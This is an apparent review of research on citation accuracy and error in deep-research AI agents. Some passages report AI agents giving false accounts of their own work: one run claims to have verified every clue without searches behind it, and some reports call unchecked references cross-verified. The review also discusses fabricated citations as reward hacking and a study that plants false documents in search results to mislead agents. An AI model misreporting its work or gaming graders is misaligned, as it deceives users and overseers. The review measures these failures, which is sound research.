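All ten systems are now old, and both deep-research products have since changed models. When Onweller and colleagues ran models from 2025 and 2026 as research agents, between 94% and 100% of the links loaded for every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.4 had one failed link out of 2,159. These figures come from Onweller and colleagues' own agent, so they don't directly describe the commercial products, but a fabrication rate of 13.3% is probably much too high for a current system.

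A model can fabricate a smaller share of its citations and still produce more fabricated references per answer if it cites more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and the number of fabricated references per response rose in every pair, even where the share of citations that were fabricated didn't. The paper conjectures that models trained with search tools learn to cite sources routinely and keep doing so without the tools. If that's right, a research agent could be especially prone to fabricating references when its search fails partway through.

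Training may also reward fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that models learn to fabricate citations because a false one scores as well as a real one when the grader doesn't open it. If so, better search alone won't solve the problem, but a check that opens every link might.

### Giving a model a link checker

Rao and colleagues tested such a check with urlhealth, a small program they wrote that classifies a web address as live, dead but archived, likely hallucinated, or unknown. Three search-augmented models could call the program while answering 435 questions from ExpertQA, a set written by specialists in 32 fields. After each check, a model could replace a bad link and test the new one.

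The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, called the link-checking tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 likely fabricated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were still not live.

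The improvement for the three stronger models is probably real, but "under 1%" is too optimistic because it leaves out the unknown links, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. In the browser check, about 11% of a sample of unknown links were dead. If each model's rate in that sample held for all its unknown links, roughly 1.5% to 3% of all links would be dead. Another table in the paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely hallucinated, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6%. That table may include links that the model proposed and later replaced.

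The comparison may also be uneven. In their main ExpertQA run, Rao and colleagues took links from the search data each company's system returned, which can include pages that the answer never cites. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in that run and 11 with the link checker. If the baseline for the link-checker experiment came from the same data, some of the drop reflects a change in which links they counted.

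None of the three models was running as a deep-research agent, but the tool would be easy to add to one. The tool checks only whether a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that contains nothing about the claim.

### What a working link tells the reader

When nearly all links work, finding that one works gives almost no information about the claim. Onweller and colleagues' figures make it possible to calculate how little. A page can support a claim only if it loads, so

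$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{link works}) = \frac{P(\text{supported})}{P(\text{link works})}$$

The last two columns apply this formula to working links and then to pages on the right topic.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim | Supported, given a working link | Supported, given a page on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% | 39% | 45% |
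| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

If a reader confirms that a GPT-5.4 citation has a working link to a page on the right topic, the chance that the page supports the claim rises only from 48% to 51%. Most readers who check a citation probably stop about there. As Onweller and colleagues allowed more tool calls, the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% even though support fell sharply, so a heavily researched report can look as well sourced as a lightly researched one.

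The support figures may be somewhat too low. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, less than a thousand words, when judging whether it was on topic. If they used the same shortened text to judge support, they would have marked claims as unsupported when the evidence appeared further down the page.

A cited page can support a false claim, so *CompareDR* (2026) has its grader give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The grader can use other sources to decide whether the claim is true, but not to decide whether the citation supports it. If a page supports only part of a claim, the verdict is "partial". If the grader can't open the page, that doesn't count as a contradiction.

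Even when a cited page supports a claim, the system may not have got the claim from that page. Rao and colleagues cite Wallat and colleagues, who found that up to 57% of citations in search-augmented answers could be "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote the claim from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match. The reader can still check such a claim against the page.

### Search mode against deep-research mode

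*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, August 2025) audited the search and deep-research modes of several products. The researchers asked each one 303 questions through its public website. Of these, 168 were debate questions, often loaded, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

A model split each answer into statements, and the researchers built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid $C$, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid $S$, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it. Comparing the grids gives two of the eight measures:

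$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}$$

The paper illustrates all eight with a small answer that has seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | Meaning | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | A reply to a debate question gives only one side | No |
| Overconfident answer | The reply is one-sided and as confident as possible | No |
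| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question | 6 of 7 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
| Source necessity | Share of sources needed to back every supported statement | 3 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 4 of 7 |
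| Citation thoroughness | Share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites | 4 of 10 |

In this example, three of the seven citations link to sources that don't support the statements they are attached to, even though five of the six relevant statements have a supporting source somewhere in the list. The finished answer doesn't show whether the system misread a page or attached the wrong link. To find out, a reader needs the record of the steps the system took.

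Four products had both modes:

| Product | Unsupported statements, search | Unsupported statements, deep research | Citation accuracy, search | Citation accuracy, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 58.9% | 12.5% | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 30.8% | 74.6% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 97.5% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.1% | 90.2% | 65.8% | 62.1% |

Deep research seems to have greatly reduced unsupported statements for ChatGPT and greatly increased them for the other three systems. Copilot's result is weak evidence about deep research, because its "Think Deeper" mode listed only 3.6 sources per answer, fewer than its search mode. Gemini Deep Research was tested without a search counterpart, and 53.6% of its statements were unsupported. The paper's results table lists Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3%, but the text gives 40.3%.

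The figures for unsupported statements may also be unreliable. For both of ChatGPT's modes, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100% (87.5 and 12.5, 41.1 and 58.9). The same is true of ARI, a second You.com research product (37.15 and 62.85). The definitions don't require this, since the unsupported share is meant to be a share of the relevant statements only. Someone may have calculated one figure by subtracting the other from 100.

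Perplexity's numbers are hard to reconcile too. Its deep-research answers averaged about seven relevant statements. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, only one answer in six would contain a supported one. But the same answers averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, and a citation is accurate only if it supports its statement. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, which is hard to believe.

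Citation accuracy is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on which statements count as relevant. It was higher in deep-research mode for three of the four products. ChatGPT's 79.1% is also close to the 78% that Rao and colleagues report for OpenAI Deep Research under DRBench's own scoring. But the model's judgments of whether sources supported the statements correlated only moderately with human annotators' judgments (0.62 on 100 checks), and about 15% of the source pages couldn't be read.

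A deep-research report can contain more bad citations than a search answer, even if its citations are more accurate overall. ChatGPT's deep-research reports averaged about 198 citations, of which roughly 41 would fail the support check. Its search answers averaged about 14, of which roughly 10 would fail.

Onweller and colleagues found that more tool calls reduced citation support, which seems to conflict with DeepTRACE's result. But they changed the search limit within one agent, whereas DeepTRACE compared finished products, whose deep-research and search modes may differ in much more than the amount of searching. DeepTRACE's accuracy measure also leaves out uncited sentences, which Onweller and colleagues' rule for closing citations includes. A product might cite more carefully in its deep-research mode and still cite less well if users could make it search longer.

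### Source quality

A cited page can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. None of DeepTRACE's measures accounts for this. Source necessity comes closest, but it only detects redundant sources, so a rumor site would count as necessary if no other source repeated its claim.

The sources a model cites depend largely on the results its search engine returns. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results returned to ChatGPT and Grok, while neither was among the leading sites for Claude. Reddit may be the best source on how a product holds up after two years, but it is a weak source for drug doses. When Rao and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on the ExpertQA questions, 18% of its links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for Claude and Gemini, even though the instructions asked for academic or scholarly sources.

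Models select which of their search results to cite. Amani and colleagues report that cited pages came from higher-ranked sites than the search results as a whole, and they interpret this as a preference for authoritative sources. But they used the Tranco ranking, which measures a site's popularity, so a specialist journal can rank far below a celebrity news site.

In the Tow Center's test, some tools also linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original publisher's version. A copy usually supports the claim as well as the original does, but it may lack later corrections.

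### Claims without a citation

A report could score perfectly on every check so far by citing one easily supported sentence and leaving the rest uncited. Transitions and arithmetic don't need citations, however, so requiring one for every sentence would be too strict. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents using graded reports, has its grader judge whether each uncited claim needs a citation.

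Amani and colleagues looked for the sources of claims in chatbot answers. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, and a citation elsewhere in the answer supported some of the others. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims matched a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing the system had cited or retrieved, and probably came from the model's memory.

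GPT-4o mini, with web search, then rated how factual the claims were on a five-point scale. The claims came from ordinary chatbot answers, so results might differ for long reports.

| Evidence for the claim | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation next to it | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| A search result the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| None found | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

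Claims with no evidence scored lowest for all four chatbots, although Claude's figures are too uncertain to show a clear difference. Claims backed by an uncited search result scored almost as high as those with a supporting citation beside them. The grader could search the web, so it may have favored claims that were easy to find there. Still, the pattern suggests that accuracy depends much more on whether a claim has evidence behind it than on whether the answer links to that evidence.

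## Tracing errors to the step that caused them

A false sentence in a finished report may come from an inaccurate page, a misread page or the model's memory. A single-pass answer leaves little to examine besides its text, but a deep-research system also leaves a record of its steps, called a trajectory. Researchers have begun checking these steps one by one to find where errors start.

### How to audit a trajectory

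Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, describe an agent that had to identify a snooker match from a set of clues and add up the points. One clue was that the losing player had turned professional between 2010 and 2017. The agent made four mistakes:

1. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking most of the clues.
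2. It called this a strong candidate and looked into when Zhao turned professional.
3. It found the year 2016 and treated the clue as satisfied, although Zhao had won the match and the clue was about the loser.
4. It couldn't confirm a clue about the referee, but finished with the same match anyway.

Most of the simpler automatic checkers flagged only the third mistake, the easiest to see, and missed the premature choice that led to it.

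To find such chains, Wang, Feng and colleagues built an auditing program called DRIFT. A person could follow the same procedure:

1. Divide the log into steps that each have one purpose, such as finding candidates or checking a date.
2. List the claims the agent relied on. For each one, note where it first appears, where it starts to affect the work, and which later steps use it.
3. Look in the log for evidence behind each claim, and label the support direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
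4. Mark a step as an error only if the agent commits to a badly supported claim there or builds on one. A guess that it later drops doesn't count.
5. Follow each chain back to its first error.

Finding the first error is hard even with this procedure, so claims about where errors begin need more caution than claims about how many there are. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, DRIFT scored 55% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 22% when the same model just read the log. But DRIFT located the first error in only 24% of runs, and in 12% of the harder ones. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, 81% of an automatic auditor's misplaced guesses fell later than the true step, by 14.5 steps on average.

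### Where errors occur

Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs on questions with known answers, using three models in two agent frameworks. Models flagged possible errors, and seven specialists checked them, each spending over 300 hours. At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the runs with a wrong final answer and in 36.9% of the runs with a right one.

Specialists marked an error in 67.7% of the runs. Runs without a marked error were right about 96% of the time, compared with about 27% for runs with one, which implies that about half of all runs ended in the right answer. The real difference may be smaller, because the specialists could see the correct answer while they worked, and people look harder for mistakes when they know that a run failed.

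A right answer can still come with a false account of how it was checked, as happened in one of the successful runs. The agent had to name an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A sub-agent reported that Alexis Peri matched, but the log contained no searches behind that report. The main agent then gave the correct title and wrote that it had independently verified every clue. A single-pass model can also make a lucky guess, but its answer rarely comes with a description of research that may not have happened.

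Searching was by far the most common activity, but only 2.9% of search steps contained an error, compared with 60.5% of steps in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer and 51.8% of steps in which it wrote the final response. The difference is partly due to how errors are defined, because an agent commits to something when it decides, while a failed search doesn't count as an error. Searches that the agent should have made but didn't are also missing from the log.

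### Four kinds of error in DeepHalluBench

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also audits commercial products. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, reconstructs each trajectory from what the product displays on its web page. It then splits the trajectory into single claims and planned actions, splits the user's question into separate conditions, and sorts errors into four categories.

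**Grounding** errors are claims that the evidence doesn't back. If a claim has no support in any retrieved page, Zhan and colleagues call it fabricated. If the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does, they call it misattributed. With $C$ for numbers of claims:

$$H_G = \frac{C_{\text{fabricated}} + C_{\text{misattributed}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

A "fabricated" claim here is one without support, and it may still be true, for example if it came from the model's training data. The count covers interim notes as well as the finished report. The grader accepts an interim note that the pages don't support if it is a reasonable inference from earlier supported claims.

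**Intent** errors are departures from the request. The system may plan an action that doesn't serve the question, or never address one of its conditions. With $A$ for actions and $Q$ for conditions:

$$H_I = \frac{A_{\text{deviating}}}{A_{\text{total}}} + \frac{Q_{\text{neglected}}}{Q_{\text{total}}}$$

**Propagation** is the share of planned actions that build on an earlier hallucinated claim:

$$H_P = \frac{A_{\text{propagated}}}{A_{\text{total}}}$$

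**Noise-induced** errors are failures to use good evidence that the system had already retrieved. Zhan and colleagues group similar passages and rank the groups by relevance to the question. An ignored group $c$ gets a larger penalty if it has many passages ($S_c$), a high rank ($R_c$ close to 1), and many lower-ranked groups that the system did use ($N_c$). They divide the total by an approximate worst case:

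$$H_N = \frac{1}{P_{\text{worst}}}\sum_{c\ \text{ignored}} \frac{S_c\,N_c}{R_c}$$

Suppose a system retrieves four groups with 3, 2, 1 and 1 passages, in order of relevance, and uses two of the groups. If it uses the first and fourth, it scores 0.17. If it uses the second and fourth, it scores 0.79, because it skipped the most relevant group. So a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the system ignored 30% of its evidence.

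| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Deviating actions | Neglected conditions | Propagated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
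| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No system did best on everything. OpenAI's system neglected the fewest of the user's conditions and had the lowest misattribution rate, but the second-highest fabrication rate. Salesforce's system used its evidence best by this measure, perhaps because it retrieved less and so had less to ignore. Retrieving less may also help explain why it neglected the most conditions.

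These rates are much higher than a typical user should expect, because Zhan and colleagues chose tasks that provoke errors. They ran 322 candidate questions through two open-source agents and kept the 75 with the highest hallucination scores, 25 from each of three sources. They then added 25 questions with no answer. They did not test a single-pass baseline, so the table can't show whether research adds or removes errors.

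The automatic grader is another source of uncertainty. Two annotators checked its output on 20 trajectories and found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. After two rounds of changes to the prompts, this fell to about 4%. The annotators used the same 20 trajectories each time, so the grader probably makes more errors on new ones. Even a 4% error rate is larger than every propagation rate in the table, though it matters little for a fabrication rate of 15%.

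### Does one error lead to the next?

Propagation rates below 2% are hard to reconcile with the "domino effect" that Zhan and colleagues describe, in which hallucinations depend strongly on earlier ones. In the 20 trajectories that people checked, the average run had about 286 claims and 155 actions. At the rates in the table, a Gemini run of that size would contain about 31 fabricated claims but only two actions that build on earlier errors. An OpenAI run would contain about 42 fabricated claims and one such action.

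The two results can both hold because they measure different things. The propagation rate covers only planned actions. For the domino effect, Zhan and colleagues also linked claims when one hallucinated claim logically implied a later one. This includes false notes that reappear in the report, which the propagation rate leaves out, but it also includes simple repetition. Two similar false claims may both come from the model's memory, with neither causing the other.

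The propagation rate may also be too low because the grader can name only one earlier claim as the source of each action. It can therefore miss an action that rests on several claims, one of them false.

Zhan and colleagues then looked at when the errors that started these chains occurred. In the Gemini and OpenAI trajectories, more than 57% of them fell in the first third of the run. This sounds like evidence that early errors are especially dangerous, but an early error also has more later steps to connect to. Suppose errors are spread evenly through a run and any two are equally likely to be linked. The earlier error of a linked pair then falls in the first third with probability

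$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%$$

So links unrelated to timing could produce almost the same figure. The comparison is rough because Zhan and colleagues may count an error only once, no matter how many later errors it connects to. In that case, chance would produce a lower share, and the 57% could reflect a real tendency.

They could draw these graphs for only three systems. Unlike the other two, Salesforce's had fewer early sources of error, and over 40% of its errors came late. Wang, Feng and colleagues also found that the first errors in failed runs were concentrated near both the beginning and the end.

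Researchers could determine whether early errors cause later ones by correcting an early false claim, restarting the run from that point, and checking whether the later errors disappear. The 57% figure alone shows where chains of similar errors begin in two products, but not that the early errors caused the later ones or that most errors belong to such chains.

Most unsupported claims in these trajectories seem not to misdirect the search, so "domino effect" is too strong a description of an ordinary run. But a single misdirected search can ruin an answer, as in the snooker case, and an average over all actions does not show how much damage these rare searches do.

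### Early evidence and repeated evidence

Besides introducing false claims, the early steps of a run can influence the end in other ways. Zhan and colleagues found that the systems used far fewer passages from later searches than from early ones. The systems' noise scores also tended to rise in later stages, even where the retrieved pages became more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that the systems stop attending to new material once early findings fill their context.

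Part of this reliance on early evidence may be reasonable, because a researcher who has answered most of a question early needs less from later pages. The bias may also be mild in some systems. When Zhan and colleagues tested Salesforce's system on 20 questions, early evidence made up 38.9% of what it used with GPT-4o and 39.4% with GPT-5. If "early" means the first third of the run, an even spread would give 33%. Using the newer model made almost no difference, which suggests that the bias comes from how the system organizes its work.

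*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a controlled study, gives better evidence that order matters. It kept the question and documents the same and changed what agents started with. The initial order of evidence affected final answers more when agents had to search for and open documents. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order effects were largely undetectable. The models could apparently weigh a fixed set of documents fairly well, but what they found first influenced which documents they went on to read.

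*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) offers a way to measure the result. Its researchers fix a pool of $N$ documents in advance and score each one from −1 (strongly against a claim) to 1 (strongly for it). The average over the whole pool,

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

is the conclusion that a reader of everything would reach. An agent sees only the documents it opens, and its early reading affects its next query, the pages it selects and when it stops. Suppose the pool has five documents at 1 and five at −1, so the average is 0. An agent that opens four of the first kind and one of the second gets an average of 0.6. It could then write a confident, one-sided report in which every citation is accurate.

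Zhan and colleagues call the second habit "homogeneity bias", a preference for evidence that appears many times over equally relevant evidence that appears rarely. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups in each run, the six systems together ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. Every system ignored a larger share of the small groups. Even among groups with almost identical relevance, the systems were more likely to use the larger ones.

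This doesn't prove that the systems prefer repetition. Zhan and colleagues count a group as used if the system uses any passage in it, so larger groups have more chances to be counted. If every passage had the same 16.4% chance of being used, independently of the others, a system would ignore 83.6% of single passages but only about 70% of pairs ($0.836^2$). Even without any preference for repetition, the difference would be larger than the one measured.

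Whatever the mechanism, a fact that appears on one page is more likely to be left out of the report than a fact on ten pages. The single page may be a correction, a failed replication or a report of a rare side effect, while the ten may all be copies of one press release. Rare facts are also the ones a model is least likely to recall. Search can recover them when a user asks for one directly, but in a long report the system also has to identify the rare fact as important.

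### What the reader can't see is missing

Each of these habits can cause an omission. Simon Willison pointed out soon after OpenAI launched Deep Research that readers can catch most hallucinations by checking the references, but can't easily spot what is missing. He meant details that the searches never turned up, which don't appear in the trajectory either. The noise scores concern evidence that the system found but left out.

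*Time to REFLECT* includes a planted example of such a loss. An agent investigating whether a stimulating environment reduces brain inflammation in mice had found a review and an experiment that both reported reductions in inflammatory markers. The researchers deleted these findings from the agent's notes and left a remark that the search had mostly returned studies of normal aging. The altered notes read like an honest account of thin evidence and contain no incorrect citation that a reader could catch.

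Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured omission on a larger scale in *DRBench Pro*. They mapped how topics connect on Wikipedia, wrote 144 research questions from parts of the map, and checked whether each report covered the connections, about 300 per question. Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search had the highest coverage score of the 16 systems, at 57%. The best dedicated deep-research product, OpenAI's older o3 version, scored 49%.

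Many of these gaps are harmless, because a good answer leaves out minor connections instead of listing all 300. The score also counts a partly covered connection as missing. Because it covers only the finished report, it can't show whether the system never found a missing fact or found it and left it out.

Automatic graders often miss such gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested them on AI-written medical notes, the best method caught just over a third of the notes with an omission at a usable rate of false alarms. Single-pass answers usually leave out more, but a few paragraphs from a chatbot look incomplete, while twenty pages with headings and a hundred links look like the result of a thorough search.

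### Questions that have no answer

DeepHalluBench also tests whether a system reports that it found nothing. Half of its 100 tasks are closed questions that call for a short answer. Of these, 25 come from BrowseComp and have an answer. In each of the other 25, Zhan and colleagues changed one detail so that no answer fits. For example, one question gave several facts about a footballer, including that he was the first from his birth country to play in the English Premier League, and asked who he was. They changed his star sign from Taurus to Scorpio. A system that overlooks this detail will name the original player and can support all the other details with real sources.

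Each system tried every question twice and got credit if either attempt was right. The right response to an unanswerable question was to report no answer. The last column is calculated from each system's overall rate of reporting no answer, so it could be off by a few questions.

| System | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions | Reported no answer to an answerable question |
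|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's 80% is less impressive when compared with the last column. The system gave up on answerable and unanswerable questions equally often, so its refusals didn't indicate whether an answer existed. Gemini apparently gave up on seven questions, all of which had answers. Zhan and colleagues credit OpenAI and Perplexity with telling the two kinds apart, but Perplexity seems to have refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Only OpenAI and Qwen refused unanswerable questions more often.

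Together, the six systems refused answerable questions about as often (39%) as unanswerable ones (37%). The results for individual systems are imprecise because there were only 25 questions of each kind. The answerable questions were also unusually hard. OpenAI's Deep Research got 28% right here, compared with 51.5% on the full BrowseComp test.

Single-pass models also have to choose between guessing and abstaining, but research can make a guess look better supported. Gemini gave wrong answers to about 40 of the 50 questions, each after a long search that a user could easily mistake for evidence that an answer exists. Salesforce gave wrong answers to only about 10, but it got none of the answerable questions right.

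### Invented content in long reports

OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, worked backward from finished reports. The team wrote a benchmark called FINDER, with 100 detailed tasks and 419 checklist items, then used about 1,000 reports to develop a list of failure types called DEFT. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts helped merge and define them over three rounds.

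| Stage | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| | Covering only part of the problem | 0.90% |
| | Sticking to a plan that isn't working | 5.60% |
| Retrieval | Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| | Finding information but not using it properly | 2.26% |
| | Failing to reconcile sources | 2.91% |
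| | Presenting weak sources as if they were strong | 2.91% |
| | Not verifying facts and sources | 8.72% |
| Generation | Padding and repetition | 2.51% |
| | Poor structure | 2.26% |
| | Wrong format or style | 10.73% |
| | Careless or overconfident analysis | 4.31% |
| | Invented content | 18.95% |

Invented content was the largest category, at nearly 20% of failures. The table can't be used to work out an error rate for any system, because this figure is a share of failures rather than of reports or claims. Many of the other failures, such as poor structure, involve no factual error.

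In one of the cases behind the table, a report on famous investors gave an audited annual return of 30.2% for Duan Yongping's family fund from 2003 to 2023. Duan is a private investor whose detailed results are generally not public, so the figure was probably invented. Another report listed 24 references, all described as cross-verified, but several led to missing pages or nonexistent entries.

In a third case, the error was a poor choice of source, not an invented fact. Gemini estimated the market for the carbon strips that carry current to metro trains, using a replacement rate from a 2017 report on high-speed rail. It had also found a more relevant source, a 2023 paper about strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line, and cited it elsewhere in its own report. A reader who checked the high-speed rail report would find the number there, and would miss the error unless they also noticed the metro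 paper.

FINDER's tasks probably encourage systems to invent content. Some require expert interviews, statistical models or at least 30 peer-reviewed references, and a system that only reads web pages can't interview anyone. The OPPO team describes a system that planned 11 chapters around data from research databases, found it couldn't access them, and filled in the chapters anyway. The team also found that invented content tended to accompany too little research. A system that fails to find something early on can therefore end up making a false claim, even if every interim note is accurate.

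Some of the claims counted as invented may be true. In a sample analysis that the team published, Gemini 2.5 Pro labels a core plugin called Bases for the note-taking program Obsidian as a report's invention, but Obsidian did introduce a core plugin with that name in 2025. The model may have treated an unfamiliar recent fact as a fabrication, a known weakness of graders that rely on memory. The published agreement between human experts and the automatic labels was high, but it covers only the three broad stages, not the 14 individual failures.

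### The same errors in two kinds of answer

In the audits, most types of error occur in both deep-research and single-pass answers, but they look different in each and take different evidence to detect.

| Error type | In a single-pass answer | In a deep-research report |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated fact | The model recalls it wrongly, or its training data is too old | The system misreads a page or copies the page's mistake, so the citation may support the false claim |
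| Unsupported claim | Every claim lacks retrieved evidence, and the reader can see that | A claim from memory sits among sourced ones and looks just like them |
| Misattribution | The model names a real work that doesn't contain the claim | The link opens a page on the right topic that doesn't support the sentence |
| Fabricated link or reference | Common when the model has to cite from memory | Rarer in recent systems, but harder to notice among a hundred working links |
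| Neglected condition | The answer ignores part of the question | The system researches a slightly different question and documents it well |
| Propagation | A false statement affects later sentences of the same answer | A false finding can also change what the system searches for, as in the snooker case |
| Reliance on early evidence | Little effect of order when the model receives all the evidence at once | The first pages influence which pages the system opens next |
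| Loss of rare evidence | The model never learned the fact well | The system retrieves the fact and leaves it out, or never finds it |
| Omission | The answer is short and looks incomplete | The report is long and looks complete |
| Failure to abstain | A confident guess | A confident guess after a long search, with sources for the parts that fit |
| Invented research | Made-up data or studies | Also false statements about the system's own work, such as having verified every reference |

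## Testing with false, missing or unusable evidence

A deep-research system may copy a false figure from a web page, cite the page correctly and pass every citation check. This can happen within an hour of the page being posted. A model answering from memory is much less exposed to this kind of error. Its training data contained false pages too, but one page among billions has little effect, and a page published after training has none.

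Ordinary benchmarks can't measure this risk well because evaluators don't know which false pages a system retrieved. Researchers can instead keep the question the same and change the evidence, for example by planting a false document or switching off the search tool.

### One false document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents in the search results of deep-research systems. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research questions, a model generated a false conclusion and documents to support it. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The planted documents claimed that a nonexistent feature of the chemistry program Gaussian 23 solves this problem automatically, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and has been adopted by 92% of research groups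 in the field. The researchers checked all the false conclusions against authoritative sources.

The study tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. A report failed only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it. A model graded the reports, and its verdicts matched human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

An average of 54.7% of reports reached the false conclusion when one document was planted, and none did without it. This difference shows that the planted document caused the failures. The result without a planted document is unsurprising, because no system would invent the same imaginary feature by itself, and those reports may still have contained other errors. Planting more documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

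Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't change Google's search results, so they supplied the documents through the product's interface for local sources and left web search on. Gemini may treat such sources differently from pages it finds itself, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

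The models could recognize these falsehoods when asked to check them. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged false. Three of these models later ran DeerFlow and WebThinker, yet the systems often based their conclusions on the false documents when they turned up during research. The systems seem to have failed mainly because nothing in the research process made them check the documents.

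The chance that an ordinary report contains such an error is much lower than 54.7%, because the planted documents, unlike most false web pages, addressed the user's exact question and were full of likely search terms. But the test may have been too easy in one respect, because it excluded every falsehood that any of the five models accepted.

A system can avoid a false conclusion by never finding the document or by finding it and not relying on it. Zhu and colleagues separate the two:

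$$\text{adoption rate} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

This table shows the results with up to three planted documents.

| Model | System | Retrieved a planted document | Adopted its conclusion, if retrieved | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
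| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker was misled much less often than DeerFlow, mostly because its searches missed the planted documents more often. Once it had retrieved one, it was almost as easily misled as DeerFlow. A stronger model didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has the highest general capability score of the three models, but it did worse than Qwen in both systems.

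### When the document appears

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied when the documents, again up to three, first entered the search results.

| First appearance | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last results before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

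Position within a list of results mattered far less than timing. Adoption was 66.2% when the documents came first in the list and 64.5% when they came last.

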